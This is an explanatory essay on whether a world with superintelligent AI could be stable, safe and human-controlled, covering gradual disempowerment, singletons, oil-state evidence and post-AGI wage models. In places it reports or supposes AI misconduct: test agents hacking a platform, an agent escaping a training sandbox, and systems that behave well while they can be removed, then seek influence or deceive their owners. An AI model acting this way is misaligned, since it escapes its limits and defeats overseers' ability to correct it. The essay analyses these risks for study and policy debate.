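# Could a stable world of superintelligent AI be safe, and would people still control it?

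## What stability, safety and control mean in this debate

Most research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about how to keep very capable systems from harming people. A smaller body of work is about what would follow if that effort succeeded. Suppose the systems behave well, governments regulate them sensibly and nobody starts a war. Medicine improves, incomes rise, courts sit and elections take place on schedule. Ministers, judges and company boards still sign the documents, but AI systems draft every option they consider, no person can check the drafts, and nobody remembers a minister refusing to sign. People no longer decide anything important in such a society, even though it is peaceful, rich and lawful.

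People disagree about whether that would be a success. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold describe something close to it as "a life in a well-curated moral zoo", where machines steer human conduct so skilfully that nobody notices the constraints. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large companies. He expected a machine to rule permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He did not want this, but he far preferred it to the outcome he feared most, everyone dying. One anonymous conversation is weak evidence about an industry, but his ranking is coherent, and much of the debate is about whether those two outcomes are the only possible ones.

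### The vocabulary

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) use a somewhat stricter definition, general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities and can bring about revolutionary advances across a very wide range of sectors. They picture machines cheap enough to replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, except where buyers specifically want something made by a person. Low cost matters as much as intelligence here, because one brilliant machine in a laboratory would be an adviser, whereas a few hundred million inexpensive copies could staff the civil service, the factories and the army.

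An AI agent is a system that pursues goals by taking actions over time. A chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when it runs inside software that lets it choose intermediate steps, act, look at the result and continue without asking permission. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI could do irreversible damage, therefore treats autonomy as a property of the whole deployment. It also distinguishes how much freedom an operator grants a system from how reliably the system uses that freedom.

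An AI has intent alignment when it tries to do what the people it works for want. An intent-aligned system can still fail at what it tries to do, and it can serve a dictator as well as a charity. Its owners may also be unable to understand what it does for them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of the AI company OpenAI, acknowledged this last point in a statement of November 2026. They wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

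Two more terms concern who holds power in the world as a whole. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. Bostrom writes that a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise stay practically undetectable in daily life, much as in the moral zoo described earlier. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind.

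The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several powerful actors, human or AI, coexist and none dominates. Today's system of states is one.

### Three properties that come apart

People who write about the future of AI often use "stable", "safe" and "under control" as near synonyms. It pays to keep them separate.

Stability is the tendency of an arrangement to persist and to recover from shocks, and it is always relative to a particular range of shocks. Sienicki and Sienicki draw a limited analogy with evolutionary game theory, where a strategy is stable if a few players trying something else cannot displace it. That result holds only while the rules of the game stay the same. Similarly, next year's AI systems may be able to upset an arrangement that today's cannot, and a long period of calm is evidence only about the disturbances that occurred.

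Safety here means that people do not suffer harm to their lives, health or livelihoods. Many people also count the loss of self-government as a harm in its own right, but including it here would make control part of safety by definition and settle the dispute with Teslo's acquaintance without any argument.

Effective control is people's ability to understand, change and reverse the main decisions that shape their society. People can have formal authority without it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep its legal powers and its physical access to the off switch but have no workable way to run essential services after using it, and that a person can approve a decision without being able to evaluate it. To have control, people need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a usable way to stop or constrain the activity. They don't need to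 approve every action. Firm limits on what a system may do, with tested procedures for when it goes wrong, can give people more control than approving actions without real scrutiny.

Each property can exist without the other two:

- **Stability alone.** A world dictatorship uses AI surveillance to head off every challenge. Bostrom thought that such technologies might make a singleton "perpetually stable". Among many states, a ruinous regime loses ground to its competitors, its people emigrate, and its neighbours offer a model for reform. A bad singleton has no neighbours. The result is lock-in, a state of affairs in which some feature of the world has become almost impossible to change. (The dictator has plenty of control, of course. The people do not.)
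- **Safety alone.** Rival AI systems run the food supply, the hospitals and the police, and run them kindly. They keep one another in check only because they happen to be about equally capable this year. Nobody comes to harm, nobody outside the machines can follow what they are doing, and the next model release could end it.
- **Control alone.** Elected governments pursue an arms race with AI-designed weapons. Their citizens can read the plans and vote to cancel them, and choose not to. Everyone lives in danger, and one technical breakthrough would upset the balance.

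The properties can also conflict. Price and Vold find a conflict between safety and control in the idea of safe AI itself. They observe that humans are "far from reliably human-friendly", so a powerful machine that merely amplified human wants would amplify human cruelty too. Safe machines would therefore have to be ethically better than their makers, and such machines can be expected to curtail some of what their makers now do. Their example is an AI that allocates resources in a health system. It might do so more fairly and efficiently than people do, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. One could reply that the machine should advise and leave the final decision to a person. People would then keep control, but the system would be only as safe as the person making the decision.

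Stability and control can also conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes letting AI take charge, yet he finds that the alternatives people suggest, apart from not building superintelligence at all, either involve something worse or are "severely unstable and would fall apart". His judgement covers only the proposals he has seen, so it does not rule out a better one, but it reflects a real tension. If people can reverse an arrangement, some of them can also wreck it, by mistake or for gain. Stability and control can still be compatible, since a constitution that allows for amendment may well outlast one that forces its critics to choose between obedience and revolt.

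### When lost influence is permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki represent how much control people have left as a number, *H*(*t*), which measures effective human agency at a time *t* on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong and effective influence). They say explicitly that the number indicates only a direction. The scale has no units, and no point on it marks where danger begins. It also doesn't show how influence is distributed, so a society in which everyone has a small say might receive the same score as one in which ten people have all the influence.

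Permanent human disempowerment, as they define it, requires more than a low *H*. People must have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and must permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. This can happen while people remain numerous and prosperous. The first condition alone would be too broad, because it would include ordinary delegation, in which people keep ways to change the objectives and the rules, and emergencies that suspend their influence for a while. Measuring *H* at one moment cannot show whether the second condition is met, because the same loss may be temporary in one place and permanent in another, depending on what remains to rebuild with.

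They therefore add a second quantity, *Q*, the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of agency, given that a specified AI-driven process is under way. The chance of permanent loss is 1 − *Q*. Because *H* describes a state of affairs and *Q* is a forecast, one can be low while the other is high.

Price and Vold's health system makes a convenient test. Imagine two countries that have each put one in charge of which hospitals open, which treatments the state pays for and where doctors train. Ministers in both approve its plans unread. An assessor might put *H* at 0.1 in each country, as far as health is concerned. (The numbers here are invented.)

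The first country keeps human planners, who run one region without the system for a month every year. It stores its records in a form that people can read, it has a second supplier, and the contract lapses every five years unless parliament renews it. Taking the decisions back would waste money and lengthen waiting lists, and the government might lose the next election, but it could still do it, so *Q* might be 0.95.

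The second country let its last planners retire decades ago. Its hospitals hold no spare stock because the system never needs any. The same system runs the power grid, the treasury and the medical schools. The minister can still legally switch it off, but patients would die within days if she did.

Even that does not make the loss permanent. A patient government could train new planners for twenty years and then withdraw from the system. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that failure to recover by some date does not show that people never will, so a claim of permanent loss must explain why recovery will remain impossible. Suppose, then, that the system also drafts the education budget and briefs the voters. It steers both away from any retraining programme, because retraining would make care worse in the meantime and the country asked it to look after patients. If nothing outside the system can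 break that loop, people can recover only through the system they are trying to leave. *Q* is now close to 0, although no machine has rebelled and the minister's powers are intact. Researchers call the slow version of this process gradual disempowerment.

The second condition may be too demanding to serve as an alarm. Nobody living in the second country could prove that it held, and a loss that lasted three centuries before someone found a way out would not meet the definition. The condition also depends heavily on what counts as "realistic". The framework is more useful earlier, while *H* is still high, because it draws attention to the things that keep *Q* up. Sienicki and Sienicki name retained expertise, decisions that people can contest, independent infrastructure and workable alternatives, all of which cost money in ordinary years and show no return until someone needs them.

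### Why the question is pressing, and how to ask it

By December 2026, AI agents could already do consequential things that nobody had asked them to do. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for developing and sharing AI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In September, after an agent broke out of a training sandbox, OpenAI temporarily stopped both training and testing its strongest models, according to the company's account in Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026) reports that such systems, used as intended, have found critical flaws in the internet's core infrastructure. Leading companies now argue in public over a handover, meaning a deliberate transfer of final authority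 over society's direction from people to AI (Mills, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, 2026). Ball, who is OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also gives a reason to doubt that AI will inevitably displace people. He told an audience at Harvard that if believers in that outcome had heard five or ten years ago what today's systems can do, they would probably have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment than has occurred.

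For any world with superintelligence that someone predicts, models or proposes, we can ask whether it is stable, whether it is safe and whether people control it. All three questions assume that the AI means well.

1. **What holds the arrangement in place?** It might be a treaty, a balance among rivals, the values of one machine, or plain dependence. These fail under different shocks, so it matters which of them is doing the work.
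2. **Can people understand it and change it?** A legal right to intervene is a start. The harder test is whether anyone has the information, the time and a workable alternative when the moment comes to refuse.
3. **Could they take power back?** A society can give up most day-to-day decisions and still be able to recover them. Another may decide nearly everything for itself today while it lets the people and institutions it would need for a recovery disappear.

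## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without an AI revolt

In January 2025, six researchers argued that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if every AI system did what its operators asked. They presented a version of the argument, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main academic meetings. As a position paper, it defends a view and does not report experiments, so its argument depends on whether its premises are true and support its conclusion.

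### From necessary to optional

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the claim that the large systems people live in, chiefly economies, states and cultures, currently give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees this. They do not claim that the systems are just. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), agrees with nearly all of their paper but finds even this claim too generous. He thinks institutions often serve people terribly, and that modern societies survive this because they produce enough surplus. The argument holds even if he is right, since it requires only that things could get much worse.

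People keep these systems serving human interests partly through explicit acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so unintentionally, because the systems need human labour and thought. An army needs soldiers who will fire when told to. A ministry needs clerks, and a factory owner who wants literate workers has a reason to support schools. Soldiers, clerks and factory workers can refuse orders, resign, work slowly or talk to a journalist. The authors think this implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever run without such people.

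If machines do the work better and more cheaply, people lose their implicit influence. Explicit acts such as boycotts and voting then lose force too, and most of the argument depends on this step. A boycott requires customers with money. An election result binds a government because officials and police will carry it out, and because ignoring it would lead to strikes and unpaid taxes. A state whose police, officials and taxpayers were all machines could still hold elections, but it is less clear whether anyone could remove a president who lost and refused to leave.

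AI may also follow bad incentives that already exist. A gambling company profits from customers who cannot stop, but its staff may be unwilling to target a man who has just lost his house. An AI system instructed to maximise lawful revenue lacks that restraint unless someone pays to add it, and a competitor may decide not to.

The obvious economic loss is wages, and economists' models differ on how much income people would keep through ownership. Losing decisions may matter more to whether people keep control. When readers questioned the paper online, one of its authors listed human judgement about where capital goes among the most important things AI would displace. A fund manager who keeps overruling a machine that outperforms her will lose her clients. Those clients still own the shares but, like most people with a pension today, have little idea what the companies are doing.

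Culture depends on people as its authors, teachers and audience, so an idea that ruins everyone who holds it will tend to run out of believers. That check weakens once AI systems write most of the news and songs, choose who sees them and keep people company. An idea can then spread because it holds attention or passes easily from machine to machine, regardless of its effect on humans. Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud in August 2025 for the careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a culture increasingly shaped by communication between machines. In the interview, Duvenaud suggested that the resources that support one person might instead run perhaps millions of virtual beings, all more sympathetic and morally better than she is. Society could come to regard spending those resources on a "legacy human" as irresponsible.

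States need people to pay taxes, administer the law and fight. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Automated policing would also remove an older check on governments: the risk that their own forces will refuse to fire on a crowd.

None of these losses has to be fatal on its own. People who lose their wages can vote for redistribution, and people whose government neglects them can organise. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that every remedy relies on another system that is also failing. Suppose that no AI system disobeys anyone, conspires or wants power, and a parliament debates a law that would reserve hospital management for people. The firms that have automated most are the richest in the country and would lose most from the law. They fund candidates and make the AI assistants that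 voters consult about the bill. The law fails, the firms grow, and the law's supporters have less money and a smaller audience when they try again.

The authors conclude that such correlated losses would probably leave people unable to command resources or influence events. Eventually people might not even be able to feed themselves, because they need land and energy that machines could use for something else. This is the least supported step in the argument. The earlier premises give good reasons to expect human influence to fall, but they do not show that everyone would lose all of it.

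### Christiano's forerunner

Six years earlier, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback, had described a similar gradual loss of human influence in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought that the usual picture of a malicious machine surprising its makers was probably wrong. He observed that trial and error works for goals one can measure quickly. A campaign can test which message gets Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether a vote for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning helps with both kinds of goal, but far more with the measurable kind.

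In his account, institutions therefore gradually come to pursue their measures instead of the goals behind them. The police bring down reported crime, eventually by suppressing complaints. Investors spend their profits trying to improve the world, and their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have. People notice some of these problems and correct the measures, until the corrections become too complicated for them and they automate that work too. Christiano did not expect a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Incomes really would rise for a while, and educated people would disagree in good faith about whether the machines' goals were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slowed automation would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

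He also described a more abrupt ending. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake, because such systems would perform well in order to gain it. They would behave well while people could still remove them, and stop once a war or a cyberattack had made recovery impossible. People might lose control without any visible violence, for example when a general gives an order and nothing happens.

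Both of Christiano's stories describe what follows if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, and his investors lose control because their advisers deceive them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may lose control even if the advisers are honest. This claim is much bolder and faces objections that don't apply to Christiano's account.

### Evidence from oil states

The central premise is that powerful institutions look after people because they need them. No country has replaced its workforce with AI, so the closest existing test is a state that can fund itself without relying on most of its citizens. Oil can make this possible, because a few wells and a small workforce can bring in enough money to run a government. Political scientists call a country that lives on such income from abroad a rentier state.

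Earlier research on these states consisted mostly of case studies from the Middle East, where almost every government was authoritarian, so there was little variation to explain. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used statistics from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured a country's reliance on oil as its fuel exports divided by its national output, and found that more reliance was strongly associated with less democracy, even after accounting for other explanations, including the influence of Islam. This was true outside the Middle East as well. Exports of other minerals showed a similar pattern, but exports of other commodities did not.

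The contrast between farming and mining fits the premise well. Ross explains that farming employs more people for the value it produces than mining does, and that its export revenue goes mostly to private hands, while the state collects much of the profit from mining.

Ross tested three ways in which oil might do this. Governments may use low taxes and patronage to relieve pressure for accountability. They may spend oil money on internal security. Or growth based on oil may fail to bring the social and cultural changes that usually lead to democracy. Ross found at least limited support for each. The point about patronage weakens the case that a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, would solve the problem, because a ruler can use generous payments to keep people quiet. The tax mechanism is more doubtful. Ross cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little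 evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand a say in how governments spent the money. Heavy taxes had produced revolts there, but no pressure for democracy.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute the whole finding. Comparing Kuwait with Denmark cannot show what oil did to Kuwait, because the two countries differ in many other ways, some of them unmeasured. Misrule may also cause oil dependence, by leaving a country with nothing else to sell. According to a response by Andersen and Ross, Haber and Menaldo assembled data on natural resource wealth from 1800 to 2006 and used country fixed effects, which in essence compare each country with itself at other times. If oil wealth keeps rulers in power, a country should become less democratic, or fail to become more so, as its oil income grows. Haber and Menaldo found no such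 systematic tendency, even in simple graphs of individual countries.

Their method is better suited to finding causes, but the long period it covers is a drawback. In much of the developing world, foreign companies took most of the profit from oil until governments nationalised the industry, largely in the 1970s. The earlier decades are therefore a poor test if what matters is money that reaches a ruler without passing through the citizens. Later studies have produced mixed results. The oil evidence makes the premise plausible but is too weak to support a forecast of permanent disempowerment.

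Norway shows that the effect, if it exists, is not inevitable. In Ross's ranking of countries by reliance on oil, based mostly on 1995 figures, Norway came sixteenth, with fuel exports worth 13.46 per cent of national output. Iran came seventeenth, with 11.95 per cent. Norway had universal suffrage by 1913 and found its first major North Sea field in 1969, so the money arrived in a country that already had strong parties, unions and courts, and voters could decide how to use it. That should encourage any democracy that expects a large income from AI, and it is a reason to repair institutions before the income arrives. But the Norwegian state continued to need Norwegians to teach in its schools, crew its navy and pay income tax. Its experience therefore suggests that a government with a large unearned income can stay accountable while it still needs its people, but is not evidence about a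 government that no longer needs them.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect that whoever controls AI able to do everyone's work would resemble the rulers of an oil state, with a rich source of income and little reason to invest in ordinary people. They do not think this is inevitable, and their remedies include spreading AI that makes individuals more productive, strengthening democratic institutions, and protecting against AI catastrophes so that fear of them does not become a reason to centralise power.

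The analogy with oil is imperfect, and AI could turn out worse or better. Oil states sell to countries that run on human labour, and they hire foreign engineers, buy foreign weapons and worry about foreign opinion. If AI replaced labour everywhere, no such countries would remain, so AI could be worse than oil. But an oilfield belongs to whoever holds the territory, while software can be copied. If many people had cheap AI, it would distribute power more like education than like oil. AI might also make societies so rich that supporting everyone took a trivial share of output, although this would still require a ruler with at least a little benevolence.

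### Why not ask the AI?

Critics in the forum discussion that followed the paper accepted that AI would do most of the work and make most of the decisions. Their main objection was that this would not cause humanity as a whole to lose power.

Suppose that researchers have solved intent alignment, so that a large shareholder has an AI that tries to serve her. Her company's board proposes to give another system permanent authority over the firm, under a mission statement that nobody can amend. Her AI warns her that she will lose control of her money, so she votes against the proposal. Self-interest is enough to motivate her, and she doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. Ministers, generals and dictators have the same motive. They may let machines run everything from day to day without giving up the final say over what the profits are for. On this view, some humans stay in charge, and the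 danger is that there will be very few of them.

Another critic asked for an existence proof, a concrete story in which every step is plausible and power ends up with machines whose values no human endorses, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. If everyone were starving while the country built gold statues for AI gods, he thought, some candidate would win an election by pointing that out. His scepticism depended on three conditions: AI systems would not lie egregiously, they would not get strong property rights before people had good reason to trust them, and there would be no world war that seemed worth the risk of destroying humanity. One of the paper's authors mostly agreed about the conditions, but expected the one about property rights to fail first, in practice if not in law, because competition would push people to hand over decisions they could not easily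 oversee.

Defenders of the paper also doubted that leaders have as much freedom as the objection requires. A chief executive or prime minister spends much of her time serving the institution she nominally runs, and may not notice. A well-behaved AI might also confirm that the country was heading towards disempowerment, but decline to help with any remedy that would destabilise the government, because that would be illegal.

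A deeper reply is that good advice does not remove a conflict of interest. In an example with invented numbers, two rival countries each choose whether to keep people in charge of important decisions or leave those decisions to faster machines. If both keep people in charge, each government values the result at 3. If only one switches to machines, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both switch, each gets 1. An honest adviser must tell each government that it does better by switching, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival keeps people in charge, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival switches. Both therefore switch and get 1, when they could have had 3. The adviser will point out that an enforceable treaty would be better for everyone, but it cannot make the rival sign or prove that the rival is keeping its word. Defenders mentioned climate change here, since governments have had detailed scientific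 advice for decades and have still done less than they agree is necessary.

The critics' answer is that these payoffs assume what they are supposed to show, namely that keeping humans in charge is expensive. A defender had proposed a contest between two teams of people and AI. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Team B asks for the same thing, provided that its humans stay in charge. The defender predicted that A would survive, with no humans in power. One critic replied that if alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power in exactly the way A's does and still let its humans decide what the resources are eventually for. It must also keep the humans alive, but he put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1 per cent of world output today, and at less in a richer world. (People would want more than food, as someone pointed out.)

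He also considered what happens if alignment is not solved. Suppose B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every value equally likely. B stops for a month to work on safety, and the work has a 1/2 chance of succeeding. B then stays ahead only if it began more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. Its chance of finishing first with an AI it controls is 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, compared with 1/2 if alignment had been solved at the start. Those odds are bad, but they describe a race that people lose because they failed to align their AI, and in which safety work causes a single delay.

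Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether human control delays a team once or keeps slowing its growth. Suppose A's resources grow at a rate *g* and B's at *g* − *c*, because human involvement slows B down. If the two teams start level, the ratio of their resources after *t* years is B/A = e^(−*ct*). With *c* at 2 percentage points a year, B has 37 per cent of A's resources after fifty years. In a faster-growing world with *c* at 20 points, B has 14 per cent after ten years. A single delay of length *d* does far less damage, because the ratio then stays at e^(−*gd*). If resources grow at 50 per cent a year, a month's delay leaves B with about 4 per cent less than A.

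Which model applies depends on what people want to keep. Keeping the right to decide what profits are for may require almost no sacrifice, as the critics say. Effective control requires more, because people have to keep up with the important decisions year after year while the machines get faster. AI can help by explaining itself well. But the right to direct profits looks a lot like ownership without understanding, and a country that kept only that right would resemble a society where people sign things they haven't read more than one that governs itself.

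The critics have the stronger argument about universal disempowerment, if alignment is solved to the standard they assume. Individuals strongly want to stay powerful, and the paper does not explain why that desire would fail everywhere at once. But by the end of one exchange, the two sides had nearly agreed on a scenario in which most humans lose control, while a few keep it and support everyone else. People outside that small group could not change the arrangement or take power back, just as they couldn't if machines ruled alone. The arrangement also might not last, because a country that spends heavily on its citizens could lose ground to one that spends only on power. The rulers would then face the two-country problem themselves.

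### A second problem after alignment

Mowshowitz had been making a similar case for some time, and he divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people must align AI with its users and developers and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose. If they succeed, they reach Phase 2, where they need an equilibrium in which people keep effective control over the future even though AI is better than them at essentially everything, by a widening margin. He knows of no good proposal for one. The alternative is to accept that people will not be in control and try to make the future go well for them anyway. He thinks this is possible but very hard, and least likely to work if people lose control by accident.

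Mowshowitz's reply to the economist Tyler Cowen bears on the dispute about shareholders. As Mowshowitz reads it, Cowen's response to the paper assumes that every AI would have an owner, who would therefore control it. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will choose to let their systems run on their own, because a system that doesn't wait for permission gets more done. Even if nobody is deceived and each owner's decision about their own system is sensible, the share of the economy that humans direct shrinks.

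He also thinks the paper overlooks a limit on rule by force. Dictators have often held nations down for a time, but they had to keep the population alive and able to produce and fight, and to worry about rebellion. He considers this more important than the link between taxes and representation. If he is right, the oil evidence understates the danger, because even the richest oil state has had to consider the risk of revolt.

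To counter gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people have. They want governments to tax AI revenue and share it out, require human oversight of key decisions and restrict what AI systems may own. They would also give people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Mowshowitz favours the tax but wonders how it would work when almost all income comes directly or indirectly from AI. An AI that may not own property can find a person to hold it for the system. He expects human overseers to know that they cannot judge what they are approving and that they may lose their jobs if they slow things down.

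He also argues that people who cannot agree to pause AI development have no hope of limiting its use, which is much harder. That is debatable, since governments failed to prevent the invention of nuclear weapons but have not used them in war since 1945. However, people can profit from deploying AI in a way they cannot from deploying nuclear weapons, so its use may be harder to limit.

Mowshowitz separates the point after which humanity has no realistic way to regain control from the later point at which people die. He quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who guessed early in 2025 that an irrecoverable loss of control could come within one to five years, through economic competition or psychological dependence, and that extinction was ten to twenty years away because robotics is difficult. These are personal estimates with no model behind them. The distinction is useful whatever the dates,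 because life could stay comfortable for years after the last good opportunity to change course. In the notation of Sienicki and Sienicki, *Q* would collapse while *H* still looked tolerable.

### The debate in October 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the idea had reached the general press. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026), researchers warned that the time to prepare is now, and one called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". A day later EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) rightly cautioned that the 2025 paper describes a possible future, not a measured outcome. It also cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found employees at more than twenty companies moving into supervisory roles. Both sides can use that finding, because supervisors are in charge of the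 machines only if they keep enough skill to tell good work from bad.

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argued the same month that the wide gap between what AI agents can do and what they can do reliably protects people from a sudden takeover for now, but also makes a slower harm more likely. Businesses want to close the gap, and he expects them to do so mostly by rebuilding human work around what AI can handle. The driverless taxi company Waymo, for example, began inside marked zones in suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and on a grid and the weather was dependably sunny. Reliable service there gave it the data to handle harder streets, and by June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than people have on the same roads. Skorburg worries more about this kind of rebuilding than about an AI revolt. An office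 that reorganises its files, deadlines and meetings so that AI agents stop making mistakes gets better results every month, but a person would find it hard to do the job there again.

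## An economy that no longer needs human workers

People who lose their jobs still have votes, and some have savings. Whether votes and savings would keep them influential depends partly on what human work would be worth once machines could do all of it, and partly on who would own the machines. Economists have modeled the first question, and compound interest calculations can answer a surprising amount of the second.

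### What a worker is worth when a machine can do the job

The two main assumptions in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) are that people eventually learn how to do every economically valuable kind of work with computers, which is what he means by artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. The supply is still finite at any given moment, so using a computer for one job means not using it for another. He also assumes competitive markets and an economy in which doubling every input doubles output.

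For each kind of work, the amount that gets done is

*x* = *l* + *c*/*α*

where *l* is human labour, *c* is the computing power assigned to the work, and *α* is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of labour. AGI makes every *α* finite, but not necessarily small. A machine therapist may need an enormous amount of computing to make up for not being human. Restrepo thinks that enough of it would do the trick, and asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a superhuman doctor because it lacked the human touch.

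He then divides work into essential ("bottleneck") and inessential ("supplementary"). Essential work has to expand if the economy is to keep growing; otherwise its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, science, policing and decision-making. Inessential work can stay at a fixed amount without limiting growth, and he suggests crafts, literature, hospitality and the work of judges as examples. Since the number of workers in the model is fixed, essential work can expand indefinitely only if machines do it. Machines end up doing every kind of essential work, sometimes alongside people, while some inessential work may stay entirely human. Classing decision-making as essential is awkward, because it is most of what people would have to keep doing to govern themselves.

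In the simplest case, where all work is essential, total output becomes

*Y* = *A*(*C* + *N*)

Here *C* is all the computing power in the economy, *N* is all human labour, measured by the computing power needed to replace it, and *A* is the output that one unit of computing power produces. Before AGI, more computers could make each worker more valuable. After AGI, computing power and labour just add together. A worker earns *A* × *α*, where *α* is the computing power needed to replace her in the job she can do that is hardest to automate. This is what her employer saves by hiring her instead of using computers, so no firm would pay more, and a firm that offered less would lose her to a competitor. People whose inessential work nobody automates earn less than this, because at a higher wage firms would save money by automating that work.

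Labour's share of total income is then *N*/(*C* + *N*). Suppose that *A* is 1 and *N* is 100, so that wages total 100. When the computers also amount to 100 units, labour gets half of all income. At 900 units it gets 10 per cent, and at 9,900 units 1 per cent. Workers' wages have not fallen, but the new income goes to whoever owns the computers.

Replacing all human workers might take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. If replacing a person takes as much computing power as their brain has, replacing eight billion people would take 80,000 to 8 million times the world's current computing power, or 16 to 23 doublings. Better software could make this happen much sooner, because a machine may not need as much computation as a brain to do the same job.

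Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up below their level before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked exactly as before, they would produce what they used to. If that were more than they earn outside, moving them would raise total output, and in a competitive economy they would already have moved. So wages outside must be at least as high as what the group would produce in the zone.

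The proof covers only the total, so individuals may still lose a great deal, particularly if advances in software set the pace of automation. In that case, a worker's pay drops suddenly when machines learn to do the last task that only people with her skills could do. The proof also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the zone needs land, its workers have to outbid the AGI economy for it. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages and land rents together would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But many people own no land, so they would receive none of the rent.

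Restrepo ends with the observation behind his paper's title, that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but after AGI nobody would notice. He treats this mainly as a loss of meaning, but it also implies that a general strike would fail.

### Models in which wages collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are more pessimistic about pay. In their model, tasks are ranked by how much computing a machine needs to perform them, and machines take over progressively harder ones. The tasks complement one another, so automation at first makes workers more valuable in the remaining tasks. But it also pushes more workers into those tasks, and eventually there are too many of them for the work left, so pay falls.

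Let *Φ* be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital (machines, factories, computers) and *L* the amount of labour. Workers stay scarce, and earn more than a unit of capital does, as long as

*K*/*L* > *Φ*/(1 − *Φ*)

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital until machines can do 10/11 (about 91 per cent) of all tasks. Past that point, some workers are doing tasks a machine could do, and competition brings everyone's wage down to what a unit of capital earns. Wages start falling before then. In one illustration with this ratio, they rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85 per cent.

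Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

- Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, forever. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year, and wages roughly keep up.
- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise a little and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while output goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year.
- Machines can do everything within five years. Wages collapse after about three.
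- Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce again.

Much of the difference between Restrepo's wage guarantee and the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model comes from the starting point. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that uses no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, too, the wage under full automation equals the wage in an economy where machines can do nothing. The collapse they describe is a fall from the much higher wage that people earn in between, while workers are scarce and have plenty of machinery to work with. Workers in rich countries are in that position now. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, the wage falls from about 1.40 units of output to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds. Restrepo's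 guarantee is sound on its assumptions, but it still allows wages to fall far below what these workers earn today.

Faster science would help workers in both models. In Restrepo's, it makes wages grow, although output grows faster and labour's share of income still goes to zero. Scarce natural resources would hurt workers. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input such as minerals, which receives a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the slow first scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

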